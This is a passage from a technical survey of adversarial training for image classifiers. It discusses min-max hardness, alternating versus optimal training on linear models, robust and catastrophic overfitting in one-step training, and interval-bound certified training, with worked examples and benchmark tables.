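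"The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization" also proves a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computation. It applies to any method that can learn about the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries such a method needs to find an approximate local min-max point is exponential in at least one of the number of dimensions, the required accuracy, and the limits on how fast the payoff and its gradient can change. For minimisation alone, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and the limit on how fast the gradient can change.

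PGD and SGD access the loss only through its values and gradients, so the result rules out a general proof that they reach such a point efficiently. It doesn't rule out success on particular networks and data, because the proof uses specially constructed payoffs. The proof also relies on constraints under which one player's choice limits what the other may do, whereas in adversarial training the perturbation budget doesn't depend on the parameters.

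The result also has a different target from the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which only requires the defender to reach a nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss. That theorem assumes a perfect or nearly perfect attacker, so the defender's search is no harder than ordinary non-smooth minimisation. For adversarial training in the sequential sense, the exponential difficulty therefore lies in the attacker's problem, as it does in the NP-hardness proofs for ReLU networks.

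Later proofs extend the hardness result to simpler games. In 2024, Martino Bernasconi and colleagues gave a shorter proof for payoffs that are polynomials of degree two, but it still uses linked constraints. In 2025, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium where both players make the same move is PPAD-complete in symmetric games with quadratic payoffs. In these games, the two players have the same options, and swapping their moves reverses the sign of the payoff. An image perturbation and a vector of network weights aren't interchangeable in this way, so this proof doesn't show that the game in adversarial training is hard either.

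## How far to optimise the model between attacks

After each attack, a training loop can take one gradient step on the model, take several, or refit the model completely. Complete refits cause the linear game to cycle, while the convergence theorems for neural networks assume one small step. Balcan and colleagues tested the cases in between by varying the number of model steps per round. They trained their linear MNIST classifier with a perturbation budget of 64/255, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01.

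With one step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as OAT. A second step lowered alternating training's robust accuracy by 10%, and a third by almost 20%, while OAT became slightly more robust with more steps. In this experiment, alternating training produced a less robust classifier as it got closer to the defender's best response.

### Why the first step is safe

Balcan and colleagues call the one-step result surprising and don't derive it, but it follows from the formula for the attack. Let $w^{(0)}$ be the weights when the attacker moves, and let $s = \mathrm{sign}(w^{(0)})$. The attack is $-y\epsilon s$, so while the defender trains on it, the hinge loss of an example is

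$$\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\, s\cdot w).$$

OAT has $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ in place of $\epsilon\, s\cdot w$. The two terms and their gradients are equal at $w = w^{(0)}$, so the first step after a fresh attack is the same step OAT would take. Training with one step per attack is therefore identical to OAT if both methods start from the same weights and see the same data. Any difference in the results must come from details such as differences in the random starting weights.

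From the second step on, the fixed attack gives the defender's loss a linear term, $\epsilon s_i w_i$, in place of OAT's penalty, $\epsilon|w_i|$. The two are equal until a weight crosses zero. After that, OAT's penalty rises again, but the linear term keeps falling, which pushes the weight further past zero. Small weights cross first, and these tend to belong to non-robust features. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient, so two steps can move any weight smaller than about 0.02 in magnitude across zero.

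Pixels that are blank in every image show how large the reward can be. They have mean 0 in both classes, so they don't help classify clean images. But if the attack follows the formula and ignores the valid pixel range, it shifts each blank pixel with a positive weight by $-\epsilon$ in every image of class +1 and by $+\epsilon$ in every image of class −1. The pixel then reveals the label exactly, and a defender who keeps training on the fixed attack learns to predict the label from the shift.

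The one-feature game shows how the damage grows with the number of steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, complete refits alternate between weights of −1 and 3. Each plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight one hundredth of the way to the current refit. $K$ steps cover a fraction $1 - 0.99^K$ of the distance, which limits how far the weight can swing around its best value, 0.

| Steps per attack | Range of the weight | Worst-case loss at the top of the range |
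|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 1.0003 |
| 10 | −0.10 to 0.29 | 1.003 |
| 100 | −0.63 to 1.90 | 1.037 |
| Complete refit | −1 to 3 | 1.075 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. For small numbers of steps, the swing is roughly proportional to the number of steps times the learning rate, so a lower learning rate makes extra steps less harmful.

### Fitting every attack perfectly

Charles, Wright and colleagues had already compared complete refits with gradient steps in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019). They study linear classifiers on two classes that a straight boundary can separate, under attacks of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. They measure robustness by the margin, the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify some training example. The best classifier's margin, $\gamma$, is larger than $\epsilon$.

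In their version of complete refitting, the defender keeps all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds and may choose any classifier that gets every example right, clean or perturbed. Charles and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially long. Their data are just two points, $\gamma v$ and $-\gamma v$, where $v$ is a direction in a space of $d$ features. For some constant $c$, the margin can stay at or below any target $\nu \le \epsilon$ for

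$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\nu^2}{(\gamma+\nu)^2}\right)$$

rounds. The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are all well separated from one another. In each round the defender can pick a new one that fits everything so far and still passes very close to the clean points.

If the defender takes one gradient step per attack on the logistic loss, the margin reaches $\epsilon$ after a number of updates that grows only polynomially in $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the clean data can need exponentially many. The proof uses Danskin's theorem to treat each update as a gradient step on the adversarial loss.

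The lower bound depends on a very unhelpful refit. An SVM trained on the two clean points would find $v$ immediately, because it maximises the margin. The theorem therefore shows that fitting all the attacked data perfectly isn't enough. It also matters which perfect fit the training method selects, and gradient descent happens to select a good one.

### When complete refits converge

Balcan and colleagues list several kinds of game in which alternating best response does converge. One is the potential game, where a single function measures what each player gains by changing its own move. Games between players with opposed interests rarely have such a function, so a condition on how strongly the players react to each other is more useful here.

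Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps*, give one for control problems such as two vehicles merging. The first player knows its own cost but sees the second only through its replies. In each round the second player replies optimally and the first takes a gradient step, which is also how adversarial training with an exact attack works. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the first player's cost in its own move. Let $L_{12}$ limit how fast its gradient changes with the second player's move, and let $L_2$ limit how fast the second player's reply changes with the first player's move. If

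$$\mu > L_{12}L_2,$$

the game has exactly one equilibrium, and play approaches it at a geometric rate for a small enough step size.

Complete refits converge under the same inequality. If the defender's move changes by a distance $D$, the attacker's reply changes by at most $L_2 D$. The defender's next refit then changes by at most $L_{12}L_2D/\mu$, which is less than $D$, so successive changes shrink.

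The one-feature game fails this test because the attacker's reply jumps from one end of the budget to the other when the weight crosses zero, and no finite $L_2$ can bound a jump. Adding a penalty of $\kappa\sigma^2/2$ to the attacker's objective for shifting each class by $\sigma$ towards the boundary smooths the reply. The attacker's best shift is then $w/\kappa$, up to the budget, and the condition becomes $\kappa > 100$. As long as the budget doesn't limit the shift, refitting the model changes the weight from $w$ to $1 - 100w/\kappa$.

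With $\kappa = 200$, complete refits starting from a weight of 0 give weights of 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and converge to 2/3. With $\kappa = 50$, starting from 0.4, they give 0.2, 0.6, −0.2 and 1.4. The budget then limits the shift, and the weight falls into the earlier cycle between −1 and 3. Gradient steps converge even with $\kappa = 50$, reaching 1/3 for any learning rate below about 67. In this game, complete refits need the condition to converge. Gradient steps do not need it, because the attacker's reply always opposes the defender's move.

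Rabbani and colleagues also work out what an imperfect reply costs. If the second player's reply is always within a distance $e$ of the exact one and the first player's step size is $\eta$, the first player's eventual distance from equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{\eta L_{12}}{1-\rho}\,e,$$

where $\rho < 1$ is the factor by which the distance shrinks in each round with exact replies. In the smoothed game with $\kappa = 200$ and a step size of 20, $\rho$ is about 0.94. If the attacker's shift is off by up to 0.001, the bound allows the weight to be off by 0.35. The true worst case is about 0.07, so the bound is loose, but the cost is proportional to the error in the attack and doesn't build up over time.

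This proportionality depends on the reply being unique and moving smoothly, which PGD's replies to a neural network often don't.

### Cycling and averaging

Small steps don't stop every kind of cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies zero-sum games in which both players learn gradually. Each player chooses the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. This works well by the usual standard, because after time $t$ a player's average payoff is at most a constant divided by $t$ below what its best fixed strategy would have earned. But if the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their options, as in matching pennies, play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium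 in fixed moves.

Suppose the payoff is $w\delta$, and the defender continuously lowers it by changing $w$ while the attacker continuously raises it by changing $\delta$. Then $w^2+\delta^2$ stays constant, so $(w,\delta)$ circles the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever. The average position over each lap is the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a similar conserved quantity for their games, and note that time averages of play converge in zero-sum games generally.

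This cycling occurs because the attacker learns as slowly as the defender. Adversarial training restarts the attack for every batch, which was enough to stop the cycling in Fiez and colleagues' small generative network.

Averaging the weights helps when the loss is convex in them, because the averaged model's loss is then at most the models' average loss. Charles and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of all the weights so far when SGD uses a single random example per update.

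Averaging the models doesn't make complete refits work well, though. In the one-feature game, the weights −1 and 3 average to 1, which has a worst-case loss of 1.015. That is better than either model in the cycle but worse than the loss of 1 that the defender gets by ignoring the feature. Averaging the attacks works better. If the defender refits to all past attacks together, as in fictitious play, the weights run −1, 1, 0.33, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.14 and so on, and approach 0.

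People who train neural networks average the weights even though the convexity argument doesn't apply, since a network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. Gowal and colleagues did so in their strongest networks, and several methods that need less computation do too. The argument can hold approximately if the averaged models are close together, which may be why practitioners average over recent updates in a single run.

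### One step per attack, exactly analysed

Two analyses from 2026 study linear models trained with one gradient step after each exact attack. The attack is therefore never approximate or out of date, so any remaining instability comes from the adversarial loss itself.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies SGD that sees a new random example at every step. As the number of features grows, the random course of training approaches a fixed curve, which Sabelli describes with a system of differential equations. The clearest case is least squares, where the model predicts a number and the loss is half the squared error. If the model's error on a clean example is $r$ and the attack may have Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, the worst loss is

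$$\tfrac12\big(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|\big)^2 = \tfrac12 r^2 + \epsilon\|w\||r| + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2 .$$

Let $R$ be the average clean loss, and let $q = \|w\|/\sqrt{2R}$ be the length of the weights relative to the typical error. If the errors have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the gradient of the average worst loss is

$$\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\epsilon q\Big)\nabla R + \Big(\epsilon^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{q}\Big) w .$$

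The attack therefore multiplies the learning rate of ordinary least squares by the first bracket and adds a penalty on large weights whose strength is the second bracket. Both the multiplier and the penalty strength change during training. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 1.08 when $q = 1$ and about 9 when $q = 100$, so a learning rate that suits the start of training can be far too high once the model fits well. Sabelli proves that SGD behaves this way up to constant factors, and that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimum. Ordinary least squares without noise does allow such a rate.

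Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, with the per-feature attack budget that is standard for images. They assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed attack. Earlier proofs for this setting needed a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with the number of features. Feng and Paudice prove that for any constant learning rate, the direction of the weights approaches the direction with the largest margin under attack. The gap after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and they give an example in which it shrinks no faster.

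That example has two points of the same class, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, and an attack budget of 1/4. The best direction gives the second feature no weight, because the attack can cancel that feature completely on the first point. Gradient descent reduces the second feature's share of the weights very slowly. At one million updates, $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is still about 0.19.

The loss is less well behaved than the direction. In ordinary training with a large learning rate, it fluctuates for a while and then falls at every step. Feng and Paudice show that under attack it can rise infinitely often. A weight that keeps crossing the kink at zero, as in the one-feature game with one step per attack, would produce such rises. Feng and Paudice also prove that no single convergence rate holds for all datasets. For any budget and any number of updates, some dataset leaves the loss above a fixed positive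 level at the end. On each dataset the loss does eventually fall about as fast as $1/t$, but it can take arbitrarily long to start doing so.

These results are a reason to lower the learning rate during training, since smaller steps cause smaller swings. In deep networks, however, lowering the learning rate can cause a different problem.

### How quickly an attack goes stale in a deep network

In the one-feature game, an attack stops working as soon as the weight changes sign. Attacks on deep networks last longer. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) attacked networks that had gone through PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attack started on the model from an earlier epoch (a pass through the training data) and continued on the model from each following epoch. With the same number of steps per epoch, attacks that covered more epochs caused higher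 loss, and over many epochs even one step per epoch gave a strong attack. The paper's training method therefore saves computing time by starting each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation.

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang and colleagues measured the same persistence without updating the attack. They collected adversarial examples that fooled a CIFAR-10 network at epoch 60 and tested them on the network from epoch 150 onwards. When the learning rate was held constant, the later network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly.

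The sign-flipping of the linear game therefore doesn't seem to dominate ordinary training of deep networks, at least while the learning rate is constant. If the network had escaped each attack by reversing itself, most of the old examples would have become harmless. Neither experiment tested what happens when the network takes many steps on each fixed attack.

### Robust overfitting

When Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the network instead classified most of the old adversarial examples correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images fell. Leslie Rice and colleagues described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it didn't appear by the end of training at a constant learning rate, but it began as soon as they lowered the rate, whichever epoch they chose. Dividing the rate by larger factors, up to 20, made the overfitting steadily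 worse.

They explain this as an imbalance between the two players. With a high learning rate, the network can't fit the fine patterns that the attack adds to each image. With a low one, it can memorise them, and it learns the wrong associations. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network learns to classify this image as a cat, and so associates some dog-like patterns with cats. A test image of a dog already contains such patterns, which makes it easier for an attacker to get it classified as a cat.

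This explanation predicts that if the network often mistook cats for dogs on attacked training images before the learning rate dropped, it should mistake dogs for cats more often on attacked test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the drop and stayed close to zero without it. For each pair of classes, the errors in the two directions also became more equal. When the researchers planted stronger misleading patterns in the training images, test robustness fell much further with a drop in the learning rate than without one.

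The evidence fits their account well but doesn't rule out a simpler one. Similar classes are easy to confuse in both directions, so any overfitting that blurs the boundary between them could produce paired errors. The experiment with planted patterns is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly.

Wang and colleagues varied the attack from none to 25 PGD steps with a budget of 20/255, and found that robust overfitting grew until the budget reached about 10/255, then shrank. They argue that a weak attack leaves the network little to memorise, and a very strong one presumably leaves patterns that are too hard to memorise. They propose three ways to restore the balance between network and attack after the learning rate drops: limiting how closely the network can fit, lowering the learning rate less, or strengthening the attack. Their combined method, ReBAT,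 showed almost no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

This imbalance differs from the failure that Balcan and colleagues found. In the linear cycle, each new attack defeats the model again, so the adversarial loss on the training data stays high. In robust overfitting, that loss keeps falling, and a lower learning rate makes the model move less between attacks. The network fits a finite set of attacked images too closely over the whole run, so taking fewer steps per attack wouldn't be an obvious remedy.

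*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradients of individual examples in ordinary and adversarial training, using one network trained on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The gradients were longer and varied more in adversarial training. When the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75, the gradients' average length and variance fell sharply in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the average length grew and the variance rose drastically.

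A high variance means that examples in a batch disagree about how the model should change, so an update may help only some of them. Dabouei and colleagues limit the influence of each example by shortening any gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a threshold $a$:

$$g_i \ \to\ \min\Big(\frac{a}{\|g_i\|},\,1\Big)\, g_i .$$

Shortening each example's gradient reportedly raised robust accuracy and reduced robust overfitting across several training methods. Computing every example's gradient separately raised the time per update from 0.60 to 5.06 seconds. The length of this gradient is closely correlated with the length of the gradient with respect to the image, which is much faster to compute for a whole batch, and estimating the first from the second cut the time to between 0.75 and 0.83 seconds. Shortened gradients also make it harder for the network to memorise a few difficult examples, which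 fits the explanation of Wang and colleagues.

### Conflicts between batches

In *AT-Field* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues attribute non-convergence to conflicts between the losses of different training examples. They leave the attacker out of the game and treat the training examples as the players, each trying to lower the loss of its own batch. Examples in the same batch share one loss, so they form a potential game, which gradient descent handles well. But examples in different batches can have opposed losses. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent then cycles and fails to converge, and that attacks make this more likely by pushing images of different classes close together in the network's internal representation.

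Examples can conflict because they all act on the same parameters, but gradient descent can still minimise the sum of their losses. For example, let one batch have the loss $(\theta-1)^2$ and the other $(\theta+1)^2$. Between −1 and 1, any change in $\theta$ that lowers one loss raises the other. Alternating gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 end up moving between −0.11 and 0.11, around the minimum of the sum at 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the range shrinks to about ±0.01. This is the ordinary noise of SGD, which also occurs without any attack.

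One of the lemmas also fails as stated. It claims that for small updates the losses of two batches must either rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. This would hold for a model with one parameter. With more parameters, the two batches' gradients can be at right angles, so an update can lower one loss while leaving the other almost unchanged.

For each adversarial example, the method finds the clean training image that the network treats most similarly and adds that image's loss to the objective with a weight of 0.1. To save time, it stores the network's outputs for the clean images and updates them every 100 steps. The theory concerns similar examples with different labels, but the method doesn't check the labels, so a matched image may well belong to the same class and cause no conflict.

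The table compares the method with others that take one attack step per model update, using an 18-layer network. "Free", from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), trains on the same batch several times in a row. Each pass computes gradients for both the model and the images, so the attack is updated along with the model and is never more than one update old. FGSM-LAW includes weight averaging, and AT-Field adds its matching step to TDAT. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint.

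| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 81.38% | 44.37% | 52.06% | 20.23% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.71% | 48.60% | 58.78% | 25.65% |
| FGSM-LAW | 82.19% | 48.12% | 58.53% | 25.62% |
| TDAT | 82.25% | 48.33% | 57.32% | 26.61% |
| AT-Field | 83.07% | 48.58% | 59.41% | 26.51% |

Under AutoAttack, AT-Field gains 0.25 points of robust accuracy over TDAT on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.10 on CIFAR-100. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to the variation between training runs that Gowal and colleagues saw. The gains are larger under weaker attacks, such as 0.83 points on both datasets under 50-step PGD, but all these methods score several points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

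The gain in clean accuracy is clearer, at 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but it may come largely from the added clean images. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the matched images from 0.1 to 0.5, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 87.84% and robust accuracy fell to 40.54%, the usual trade-off. Choosing similar images seems to matter, since matching at random or with the least similar images returned the results to the baseline. The matching step adds 20–50% to the computation needed for training.

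## Substitutes for the closed-form worst case in neural networks

Optimal adversarial training (OAT) works for a linear classifier because one formula, which uses only the sign of each weight, gives the worst perturbation for every model the defender might choose. A neural network has no fixed weight on a pixel. The nearest equivalent is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel, which changes as the attacker perturbs the image. Some researchers use the linear formula as an approximation near the original image. Others replace it with an upper bound on the worst loss, train a second network to produce attacks, reuse old perturbations, or let the attacker change something other than the input.

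### The linear formula as an approximation

For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear in $\delta$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which maximises the right-hand side within the budget. For a linear classifier, $g$ is a positive multiple of $-yw$ wherever the loss isn't flat, so FGSM returns the exact answer, $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) treats PGD as a discrete-step version of an ideal attack that follows the gradient continuously. One step is enough for a linear model because the gradient's direction never changes.

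If the linear estimate of a curved loss is off by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, where $\beta$ measures the curvature and $\epsilon$ is the budget, then FGSM reaches a loss of at least $L + \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \beta\epsilon^2/2$. No perturbation within the budget can exceed $L + \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \beta\epsilon^2/2$, so FGSM comes within $\beta\epsilon^2$ of the worst case. Doubling the budget quadruples this possible error. However, the defender can change $\beta$ during training because it depends on the model.

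### How a model defeats a one-step attack

Take a pixel that is already black, so the attacker can only brighten it, by up to 1 on some scale. Let the loss after brightening it by $\delta$ be

$$0.5 + k\,(\delta - 1.1\,\delta^2),$$

where $k \ge 0$ is a parameter of the model. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is $k$, so for any positive $k$ FGSM brightens the pixel by the full amount.

| $k$ | Loss on the clean image | Loss under FGSM | True worst loss |
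|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.41 |

A defender who trains on FGSM perturbations can lower its training loss by raising $k$, but this raises the true worst-case loss. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means the model's answer is wrong. At $k = 1$, the model therefore classifies the image correctly when it is clean and under FGSM, but misclassifies it if the attacker brightens the pixel by about half.

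*SORA* (2026), a study of one-step attacks, describes catastrophic overfitting as a sudden fall to 0% accuracy under PGD within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out that, unlike in robust overfitting, the network overfits to one type of attack and fails on training and test images alike. They plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 images as a network collapsed and found that it was highest in the middle of the allowed set, not at its edge.

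In the example, FGSM lowers the loss below its value on the clean image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such perturbations abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse. The perturbation also reveals the label, because the attack's direction depends on it. A blank pixel also reveals the label in the linear game when the defender keeps training on a fixed attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. This comparison fits the observation that, after FGSM training, a network can be much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

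### Random starts and their limits

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter made one-step training popular in 2020. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM had 0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255. They then started the attack at a random point within the budget, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the result. Accuracy under PGD rose to about 46%, roughly the same as with PGD training. They could train a network to 45% in six minutes. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0% again.

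Later that year, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. If the sign of the gradient doesn't depend on the starting point, a pixel that starts at a uniformly random offset between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and takes a step of $1.25\epsilon$ ends, after clipping, at a root-mean-square distance of $0.89\epsilon$ from its original value. A step of $1.75\epsilon$ gives $0.99\epsilon$, and a step of $2\epsilon$ always ends at the edge of the budget, as FGSM does. This agrees with the results of Huang, Fan and colleagues, whose network collapsed with a step of 14/255 but not with a step of 10/255, at a budget of 8/255.

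A shorter perturbation delays the problem without removing its cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start training also fell to 0% at a budget of 16/255, and that even a network with one convolutional layer could collapse. Their remedy, gradient alignment, penalises

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random point within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient has the same direction throughout the allowed set, which is the condition that makes FGSM exact. It brought accuracy at 16/255 to about 29%. But the penalty contains a gradient, so the update needs second derivatives, and Huang, Fan and colleagues put the cost at five times that of ordinary training.

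Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020) used a similar penalty in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*. They measured how much the gradient changes along the FGSM direction, and found that this curvature rose sharply when robustness collapsed but stayed small in PGD training. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training without the penalty gave 9.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for PGD training. With the penalty, they reported higher accuracy than PGD training, and 50 epochs took 106 minutes instead of 214. However, their PGD training used 20 steps. Using 10 steps would require about half as many gradient computations and cut PGD training to roughly 112 minutes, removing most of the time saving.

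### A collapse followed batch by batch

Measurements taken once per epoch give no warning of a collapse in robust accuracy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, therefore saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. It had already been declining for 200 to 300 batches. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so that attack would not have revealed the collapse.

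In the example with the black pixel, the defender gains by raising $k$. Pan's measurements suggest that the gain in a real network is small or absent. Pan measured training loss and accuracy under PGD along straight lines in parameter space, each running from a running average of the weights to the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, but on the lines that ended in a collapsed network, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift there through the noise of SGD and that nothing in training brings them back. However, averaged weights often fit slightly better than the current ones, so a comparison that starts from them could hide a small gain. Either way, a loss computed from FGSM perturbations can't correct the damage.

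The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan uses them as a backup. If accuracy under PGD on a small validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value, training restarts from the averaged weights. The underlying one-step method also makes the network give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images. The method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the backup and in none of four with it.

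Three of those four runs never needed the backup, so the evidence for it comes mostly from one run. That run finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10. The backup also fails for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also notes that in one run of the underlying method, validation accuracy stayed high even though test robustness had been lost.

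### What one-step training achieves

Pan compares the result with published figures for about twenty one-step methods, all for an 18-layer network at a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so plain FGSM doesn't score zero. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
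|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| Pan | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

The best one-step methods match PGD when PGD also uses weight averaging, as one-step methods commonly do. Averaging alone adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, much more than the differences among the best attacks. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run, PGD training about 2 hours, and the fastest of the strong one-step methods 0.7 to 0.8 hours. The one-step methods are therefore faster than PGD, but by far less than a factor of ten, because avoiding collapse takes extra computation.

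The larger problem is that results vary widely between runs. The standard deviation was 5.33 points for the random start on CIFAR-10 and 11.65 points for the penalty on abnormal examples on Tiny ImageNet, where it exceeded the penalty's average score. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* reports that its penalty effectively eliminates catastrophic overfitting, but the Tiny ImageNet result suggests that this isn't true on every dataset.

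Changing the shape of the step is another remedy. If the attacker's limit is on the $p$-norm of the perturbation, the exact answer for a linear loss is

$$\delta_i \propto \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

which approaches FGSM as $p$ grows. At a finite $p$, pixels with tiny gradients move less than the others, whereas FGSM moves every pixel equally. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combines such a step with random noise and a penalty on changes in the output. It reports 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 1.42 times the cost of FGSM training. With the same recipe and an ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed. This points to the shape of the step as the cause, though one run in three is thin evidence.

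### Upper bounds in place of attacks

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, which makes the model look less robust than it is but gives a guarantee. Sven Gowal and a different group of colleagues proposed a cheap bound in 2018, called interval bound propagation (IBP). It tracks a range for every value in the network, starting with each pixel's range $[x_i - \epsilon, x_i + \epsilon]$. If the inputs to a layer $z = Wx + b$ have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

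$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. At the end, the method takes the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible scores of the others, and computes the cross-entropy from those. This can't be smaller than the worst-case cross-entropy. No search is involved, so a bound costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

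For a linear classifier, the half-width of the score interval is $\sum_i |w_i|\,\epsilon = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the lowest possible margin is $y\,w\cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1$. OAT uses the same margin, so it is a special case of training on interval bounds in which the bound is tight.

This equality can fail with just two layers. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input $x$ and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP gives the range $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$ because it doesn't account for the units sharing an input. The same problem arises in the small ReLU network used earlier to show how an exact solver works. The wrong class's lead there was $-0.6 + h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$, with $h_1$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5 and $h_3$ between 0 and 0.4.

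| Method | Largest lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|
| PGD, from half of the starting points | −0.1 |
| Exact answer | 0.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 |
| IBP | 1.2 |

IBP lets $h_1$ and $h_3$ reach their highest values together, although one needs a positive $\delta$ and the other a negative one.

The defender can tighten the bound by choosing weights that keep the ranges from growing much, but such networks fit images less well. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original IBP networks had a clean accuracy of about 49% and a proven robust accuracy of about 32%. Gowal and colleagues' best PGD-trained network without extra data had a clean accuracy of 85.29% and an estimated robust accuracy of 57.20%.

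Training with tighter linear relaxations often gives worse results than training with IBP, even though IBP's bounds are looser. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found in 2021 that the tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to lower by gradient descent. The defender therefore needs a bound that is easy to optimise as well as accurate at a fixed set of weights.

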